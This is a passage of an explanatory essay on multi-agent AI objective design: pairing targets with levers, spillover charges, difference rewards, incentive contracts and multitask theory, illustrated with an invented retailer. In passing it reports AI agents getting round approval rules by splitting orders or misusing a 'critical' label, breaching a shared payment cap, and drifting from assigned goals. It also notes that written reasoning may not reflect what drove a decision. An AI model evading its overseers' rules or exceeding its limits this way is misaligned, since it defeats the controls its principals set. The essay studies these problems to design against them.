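Another test requires each agent, before acting, to write down what it predicts the others will do. In an example with a different retailer, the inventory agent expects the pricing agent to lower prices, but the pricing agent is about to raise them. Repeated errors of this kind show that an agent misunderstands the others, even if it does its own job well.

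Testers also need to check the language model's classifications of the agents' behaviour against human judgements, and to repeat the check after any significant change to the system. Reid and colleagues add that an agent's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its decision. In Werewolf the reasoning did reveal the objective, but it may not do so elsewhere, so testers should give more weight to actions and results.

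Testers can also freeze one agent at a time in the simulation to measure the relative gain, as engineers do for controllers. A negative value would be a reason to change the pairing.

### The experiment that is missing

None of the studies described here varies which agent gets which target while holding everything else fixed. Fauchard and colleagues come closest, but they gave one player a new objective instead of swapping two players' objectives, so the set of goals in the game changed along with who held them.

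A direct test could use the retailer's invented effect matrix to simulate a business in which two copies of one model each control a single lever. In the first arrangement, the agent that sets orders would be responsible for availability and the agent that sets approval would be responsible for tied-up cash. In the second, the experimenter would swap the two sentences that state the targets. The model, the other instructions, the information, the number of rounds and the random disturbances would stay the same.

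The levers should have neutral names, because a language model may have learned from its training data that whoever places orders usually looks after stock. In half of the runs, the experimenter would also swap the two levers' effects. If the relative-effect rule holds, this swap should make the better arrangement the worse one.

If agents simply correct their own gaps at the same time, the theory predicts that every two rounds the gaps will shrink to 30% of their size in the first arrangement and grow to 3.3 times their size in the second. Suppose management again wants availability to rise by 2 and tied-up cash to fall by 4. In the second arrangement, the agents would begin by cutting orders by 1.33 and loosening approval by 1. Availability would fall by 3.3 and tied-up cash would rise by 1, so both would be further from their targets.

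A short program that follows this correction rule would provide a baseline. Language-model agents might do better than the program because they can detect that their corrections are making things worse. Comparing runs with and without messages between the agents would show how much of any improvement comes from communication. The experimenter should also freeze each agent in turn to confirm that the other can reach its target alone under both arrangements. Making both agents responsible for both targets would show what is lost by separating the goals.

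The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. If 90% of runs converge in the first arrangement and 50% in the second, about 20 runs of each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Detecting a fall from 90% to 75% would take about 100 runs of each.

At first, the agents should only be able to choose a number for their lever. A later version could also allow actions such as splitting orders, which would show whether a good pairing still helps once the agents can find instruments that nobody meant to give them.

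## Proposals for writing spillovers into each agent's goal

A designer who writes the agents' instructions can choose which agent is responsible for which target, and can also change each agent's objective to account for its effects on the others' targets. Changing the objectives could prevent conflicts, whereas the controllers in mobile networks settle conflicts between commands that programs have already sent. It helps only if the agents pursue the objectives they receive.

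### Agents that ignore their goals and agents that collide

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) distinguishes two ways delegation can go wrong. In a control failure, an agent does not act on the preferences of its principal, the person or department it works for. In a cooperation failure, the agents act on their principals' preferences but still produce a poor joint result.

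Each failure can come from a lack of alignment or a lack of capability, which gives four measures, each from 0 to 1. Individual alignment measures how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's. Individual capability measures how close the agent comes to its best response to the others. Collective alignment measures how closely the agents' preferences match one another. Collective capability is the share of the welfare lost in the worst equilibrium that the agents recover, for example by communicating or making commitments.

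Even with perfect control, the result can be very bad. Suppose two agents can each hold back or push. If both hold back, each principal gets 0.99. If only one pushes, its principal gets 1 and the other principal gets 0. If both push, each principal gets 0.01. Pushing is better for each agent whatever the other does, so both push, and each principal gets 0.01 instead of 0.99. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss in a game's only equilibrium can be arbitrarily close to the full difference between the best and worst payoffs.

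They also generated random games with about ten outcomes each and varied one measure at a time while holding the others at 0.9. The principals' welfare rose with every measure, but more with alignment than with capability, probably because coordination is easy in such small games. Capability was also harder to estimate from data. Estimating it required seeing the agents act both alone and together, which a company can arrange in a simulation.

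The portfolio managers that drifted from their assigned goal in the experiment by Menon and colleagues are an example of control failure. A better-written goal would not have helped if they had drifted from that too. The retailer's agents, however, came into conflict while pursuing their assigned goals. The designs that follow address such conflicts.

### One common objective

The simplest change is to give both of the retailer's agents the same loss function. With equal weights on the two targets, it is

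*L* = (4*x* − 2*z* − 2)² + (3*x* − 5*z* + 4)²

where *x* is the change in orders and *z* the change in approval, as before. The two agents can rest only where neither can reduce *L* by moving its own lever, and the only such point is the joint solution, with *x* at 9/7 and *z* at 11/7. The designer doesn't need to pair agents with targets, so cannot choose the wrong pairing.

However, the agents may reach the solution slowly. Before approval changes, the orders agent's best move is to cut orders by only 0.16, because tied-up cash is further from its target than availability is. The approval agent tightens by 0.55. These first moves reduce *L* from 20 to 14.6, whereas the first moves of agents with separate targets reduce it to 4.8. If both agents keep making their best moves simultaneously, the gaps shrink to 73% of their size every two rounds, compared with 30% under separate targets. In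 this example, agents with separate targets therefore reach the solution faster than agents with the common objective if the targets are paired well, but never reach it if they are paired badly.

These calculations assume that the agents know the effect matrix. An agent that learns by trial and error has a harder problem, because the common score also depends on what the other agents did. Suppose both agents start from zero and try raising their levers by 0.1. *L* falls from 20 to 17.68, so the orders agent's change appears to have helped. But if it had kept its lever at zero, *L* would have fallen further, to 17.09. The approval agent produced the whole improvement, and the extra orders cancelled part of it. With a hundred agents, one agent's effect on the score is hard to distinguish from the others'.

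A common objective also requires someone to choose weights for all the targets, and every agent must receive at least the overall score. To calculate its best move, an agent needs the current state of every target as well. Sharing this data conflicts with the separation of data between departments, which is often a reason for having several agents.

### A charge for harm to other targets

A charge lets each agent keep its own target but makes it pay for its effects on the others'. Economists associate the idea with Arthur Pigou, who proposed it in 1920. If *u*ᵢ is agent *i*'s instrument and *L*ᵢ its loss, the agent minimises

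*L*ᵢ + *p*ᵢ*u*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ = Σ ∂*L*ⱼ/∂*u*ᵢ, summed over all other agents *j*

At the start, the retailer's tied-up cash is 4 above its target and each unit of orders adds 3, so the charge on orders is 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 per unit. The charge on approval is 8. In response, the orders agent cuts orders by 0.25 and the approval agent tightens approval by 0.64. These moves change the gaps, so the charges must change too. The agents overshoot in growing swings if they respond fully to each new pair of charges, but they converge to the joint solution if each moves only halfway. Both charges are zero there because neither lever does any more harm.

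At any given point, the charge gives an agent the same incentive to move its lever as the common objective does. With the charge, though, the orders agent sees only its own target and the rate it is charged, while whoever sets that rate must know the spillover, the weights and the state of the other target.

As with Mundell's pairing, the direction of a spillover matters more than its exact size, and errors in the size may do little damage. Suppose approval is fixed, so orders are the only lever for both targets. Without a charge, the orders agent closes its own gap and the combined loss is 30.25. With an accurate charge, the loss is 19.36. If the designer believes that a unit of orders adds 2 to tied-up cash instead of 3, the loss is 20, which still gives 94% of the possible improvement. But if the designer gets the sign wrong and believes that a unit of orders reduces tied-up cash by 3,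 the charge becomes a subsidy and the loss rises to 247.

Road tolls are a familiar charge of this kind. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, describe two towns joined by two routes. Each route has a narrow stretch, which costs each user 10 times the number of travellers on it, and a long stretch, which costs each user 50 plus the number of travellers on it. Six travellers divide evenly between the routes, and each has a total cost of 83. A new road then links the two narrow stretches and costs each user 10 plus the number of travellers on it. In the new equilibrium, two travellers take the link and two take each old route, which raises everyone's cost to 92. Travellers who take the link ignore the congestion they cause on the narrow stretches. A toll of 3 on the new road would be enough to keep all six off it and bring each traveller's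 cost back to 83.

*Mechanism-Based Intelligence* (Grassi, 2026) applies such charges to AI agents. A planner writes the system's loss as a differentiable function of all the agents' actions. A program calculates the slope of that loss with respect to each action by backpropagation, the method used to train neural networks, and sends each agent the slope for its action as a price. The agent subtracts its own costs, which the planner doesn't need to know.

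Grassi proves that the only Nash equilibrium is the best outcome for the whole system if the system loss plus all private costs is smooth and strictly convex, so that it has a single valley. Agents that follow their prices in steps reach this equilibrium if the steps are small enough. In the retailer's case, a step must be less than 0.02 times the slope. When the agents' outputs add up to one total, the largest safe step is inversely proportional to the number of agents, so larger groups take longer.

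In simulations, the system's loss was 9.1 times lower than under free-riding with 100 identical agents, 1.6 times lower with five power producers that had different costs, and 1.4 times lower with agents linked in a more complex chain of effects. Under free-riding, each agent bears its own costs plus an equal share of the system loss. With 100 agents that share is only 1%, so free-riding is a weak baseline. Agents that each bore their own costs plus the whole system loss would reach the same equilibrium as with Grassi's prices, but the prices also give them a direct signal of which way to move.

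When the loss had several local minima, the agents settled in one that was 45% better than free-riding but 62% worse than the best. The theory also covers only actions that vary continuously, such as an order volume. It doesn't account for splitting an order or marking it critical unless the planner has already included those actions in the loss.

### Difference rewards

A difference reward pays an agent the team's result minus what the result would have been without that agent's action:

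*D*ᵢ = *G*(*u*) − *G*(*u* with *u*ᵢ replaced by a default)

Here *G* is the team's result, which for the retailer is −*L*. The subtracted term does not depend on what agent *i* does, so the agent can raise its own reward only by raising the team's result. In the earlier trial, where both agents raised their levers by 0.1, the orders agent would have received 17.09 − 17.68 = −0.59, which is correctly negative because its extra orders lowered the team's result.

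| Design | What the orders agent tries to achieve | Needed to calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Common objective | Low *L* | Both gaps, weights |
| Spillover charge | Low availability loss plus charge | Both gaps, weights, effect of orders on cash |
| Difference reward | High (*L* without its change − *L*) | Both gaps, weights, effects of orders on both targets |

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, tested this idea on a version of a puzzle about a crowded bar. Each week, 168 learning agents each choose one of seven nights to attend. A night with *y* visitors produces a value of *y*e^(−*y*/6), which is highest with six visitors, and the team's result is the total for the week. The best arrangement sends six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the remaining night, which then produces almost no value.

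The experiment compared three rewards. The first divided each night's value equally among its visitors, the second gave every agent the week's total, and the third was a difference reward. A seventh visitor reduces a night's value from 2.207 to 2.180. That visitor's difference reward is −0.027, but their equal share is still 0.31, so agents rewarded with equal shares crowd into every night.

In a typical run after 2,000 weeks, the total value was 13.05 with difference rewards, 6.01 with the common total and 3.25 with equal shares. The common total eventually led to the best arrangement, but it took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as difference rewards. When only one night counted, the common total took 1,250 weeks, five times as long as difference rewards. With equal shares, results got worse over time. Difference rewards also needed less information, since each agent had to know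 only the attendance on its own night.

Equal shares fail even though they add up exactly to the team's result and anything that benefits every agent therefore benefits the team. Wolpert and colleagues instead require that when only one agent changes its action, its reward and the team's result move in the same direction. The common objective and the difference reward both meet this requirement, but the difference reward is easier to learn from because it removes much of the variation that other agents cause.

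How much noise the difference reward removes depends on the default. In the bar problem, each agent has only a small effect on the rest, but the retailer's two levers interact strongly. Suppose orders are up by 0.5 and approval by 0.8, and the approval agent tightens by another 0.1. The common objective changes by 0.57, but the orders agent's difference reward changes by 2.30. The difference reward is the noisier signal here because it compares the current orders with no change in orders, and that comparison depends heavily on approval. Using the agent's previous setting as the default would solve this, because its reward would then be zero whenever it left orders alone. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* gives the general form, which lets a designer subtract any term that does not depend on the agent's own action.

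Difference rewards do not add up to the team's gain. At the retailer's joint solution, *L* has fallen by 20, but measured against a default of no change, the orders agent receives 41 and the approval agent 72, because either change would do harm without the other. This does not matter if the rewards are only numbers for training, but if they are real budgets, the company has to cover the difference. Grassi's payments have the same problem.

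Lasting effects add another difficulty. An order placed today affects stock for months, so the comparison has to remove every later consequence of the agent's action. Wolpert and colleagues show that it is enough to estimate which later events the action influenced and set those to a fixed value in the formula for the team's result, without simulating what would otherwise have happened.

### When effort is costly and results are noisy

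The economists Dasaratha, Golub and Shah (2026) approach the same question through pay. *Incentive Design with Spillovers* considers a team whose manager sees only the outcome of a joint project and can pay bonuses but not impose fines. The spillovers in this model are effects on motivation. If one member works harder, an hour of a colleague's work may become more valuable to the project, so the colleague works harder too.

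They prove that under the best contract, the following product is the same for every member who receives a bonus:

productivity × centrality × responsiveness

Productivity is how much a little more of a member's effort improves the team's performance. Centrality also counts the extra effort this induces in others, directly and through further rounds of reactions. Responsiveness is how readily the member's effort rises with pay. If the product of these three were higher for one member than for another, the manager could gain by moving some of the second member's bonus to the first. The result assumes that effort changes smoothly when the contract changes slightly.

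In a numerical example with four team members, two are twice as productive alone as the others, but their effort complements their colleagues' only half as much. When complementarities are very weak, the best contract pays the productive pair about sixteen times as much as the other pair. When complementarities are strong, it pays the other pair much more. A manager who ignores strong spillovers can lose most of the potential profit. Dasaratha and colleagues find that moderate measurement errors are tolerable when spillovers are moderate. But if spillovers are strong and the team nearly splits into separate groups, a tiny error can send the bonuses to the wrong group.

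Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, applies this kind of theory to identical AI agents paid on one noisy measure of their combined output. The noise grows with the number of agents *n*. Each agent receives a fraction *b* of the measured output, and for a given team size the best value is

*b* = *q*/(1 + *rcG*(*n*)σ²)

where *q* is the price of output, *r* is the agents' aversion to risk, *c* is the cost of effort, and *G*(*n*)σ² is the variance of the noise. Suppose *G* is proportional to *n*², and the team has the best size for its circumstances. Then *b* is half of *q*. If σ² quadruples and the team size is fixed, *b* should fall to a fifth of *q*. But if the designer can also change the team, the best response is to halve the number of agents and leave *b* as it was. Ray proves that the reward stays exactly constant only when *G* is a power of *n*. For other functions it changes,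 but by less than it would in a team of fixed size.

This result depends on agents being risk-averse. Ray argues that they might be, because an agent with a very low payoff could exhaust its budget and shut down. But many AI agents maximise expected reward, in which case *r* is zero, the noise drops out of the formula and there is no best team size. Large teams would still make it hard for learning agents to detect their own contribution, which is a separate reason to score small groups. Ray's paper is theoretical and leaves tests to future work. Neither model transfers directly to a company that runs its own software, because the agents need no wages. They may have similar problems if they compete for computing time.

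### Goals that deliberately differ from the designer's

A designer sometimes does better with an agent whose objective differs from the designer's own, although the proposals so far have tried to bring the two closer. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, shows that society can gain by appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than society does.

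A small model with invented numbers shows why. Output *y*, in percent above its normal level, depends on how far inflation π exceeds the inflation πᵉ that people expected when they agreed on wages:

*y* = π − πᵉ + ε

The shock ε has a variance of 4, and the bank observes it before acting. Society's loss is π² + (*y* − 2)², so society wants output 2% above normal. Once wages are fixed, a bank that shares this objective creates some inflation to raise output. People foresee this and expect 2% inflation, so on average the country gets 2% inflation and no extra output.

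| Central banker | Average inflation | Standard deviation of output | Society's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares society's objective | 2.0% | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| Weighs inflation 3.2 times as much | 0.6% | 1.5 | 6.9 |
| Cares only about inflation | 0% | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Society's weights, but wants inflation of −2% | 0% | 1.0 | 6.0 |

Rogoff found that the best extra weight on inflation is large but finite, because a stricter banker does less to protect employment from shocks. The last row illustrates a later proposal, which is to lower the target value for inflation. *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* shows that this can remove the bias without making output more variable, as long as output's deviations do not persist from one period to the next. In *Rogoff's Conservative Central Banker Restored*, Herrendorf and Lockwood defend the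 extra weight for cases where wage-setters learn something about the shock before they sign contracts. The bias then varies, so a fixed target value may not remove it.

Rogoff's argument applies only if others predict the agent's behaviour and take advantage of it. If they do not, giving the agent a different goal is a mistake. The retailer's approval procedure has a similar weakness, since it let through any order marked critical. An approval agent that cared more about cash than the firm does would let fewer of these orders through, which could discourage misuse of the label. It would also delay some orders that really were critical.

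*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives obtaining information as another reason to depart from the designer's goal. Suppose a company can change its policy in either of two opposite directions, but should do so only if there is evidence for one direction and none for the other. Each investigation costs 1 and finds evidence a quarter of the time. The company can reward investigators only according to the final decision.

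A single investigator gets a reward if the policy changes. One investigation leads to a change 25% of the time and two lead to a change 37.5% of the time, because opposing evidence cancels out. The second investigation therefore adds only 12.5 percentage points, and the reward must be at least 8 to make the second one worthwhile. At that reward, the expected payment is 3. The investigator also has a reason to hide evidence that would cancel what it has already found.

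Two advocates are each rewarded if the policy moves in their own direction, and each succeeds 18.75% of the time. A reward of 5.33 is enough for each, so the expected payment for both is 2 in total. *Partisan Advocates* extends this work to contracts that reward the information itself, and also finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones.

AI agents may not try to avoid effort, but an agent scored on whether its advice leads to a change has the same reason to stop after finding evidence for one side. The advocates only supply arguments, and someone else decides. If they could also carry out the decisions, their opposed goals would lead them to escalate their efforts against each other, like two agents given different values for the same target. The retailer could therefore let its inventory and cash agents argue about an order, as long as neither could place, split or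 block it.

### Goals that are hard to measure

Every design so far needs a number for each target. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, explain why a firm may prefer to pay a fixed wage even when it can measure output well and its employees respond strongly to bonuses. If an employee has several tasks and the firm can measure only one, a bonus for that task draws the employee's attention away from the rest.

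Suppose a purchasing agent divides ten hours of computing time between finding low prices, which the firm can measure, and checking suppliers' reliability, which it cannot. If the value to the firm is the square root of the product of the hours spent on each, an even split is worth 5, a nine-to-one split is worth 3, and spending all ten hours on prices is worth nothing. An agent scored only on prices spends all ten hours on them, and giving prices a smaller weight does not change this if they are still the only target in the objective.

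A designer cannot count on a software agent trained to raise a score to divide its time sensibly, as a person on a fixed wage may do out of habit or professional pride. One remedy from Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory is to give the tasks that are easy to measure to one agent and the rest to another. Another is to regulate what the agent does. If the designer requires at least four hours of checks, the purchasing agent spends six hours on prices and four on reliability, which is worth 4.9, almost as much as the even split.

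A rule on actions is therefore better than a rule on outcomes when the designer can recognise a sensible action more easily than measure its result. It is also better when harm appears late, cannot be undone or rises sharply at a threshold. The customer-service agents tested by Ma and colleagues broke a shared payment cap. A charge for overspending would come too late if the money had already gone, but a firm limit on each agent's share would prevent the breach. A rule on actions is also safer when nobody knows whether a spillover is helpful or harmful, since a charge with the wrong sign would reward harm.

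Rules on outcomes are better when the right action depends on circumstances the designer cannot foresee. Closing the new road between the two towns would bring the six travellers' costs back to 83, just as the toll does. But a lone traveller's cost is 31 with the road and 61 without it, so closing the road would add 30, while the toll adds only 3.

An agent may also get around a rule on actions and cause the same harm, as the retailer's inventory agent did by splitting its orders. A weekly limit on total purchases from each supplier would have stopped that, but the agent might then have spread its orders over more suppliers. Each revision brings the rule closer to a limit on the outcome the firm cares about, the total cash tied up in stock.
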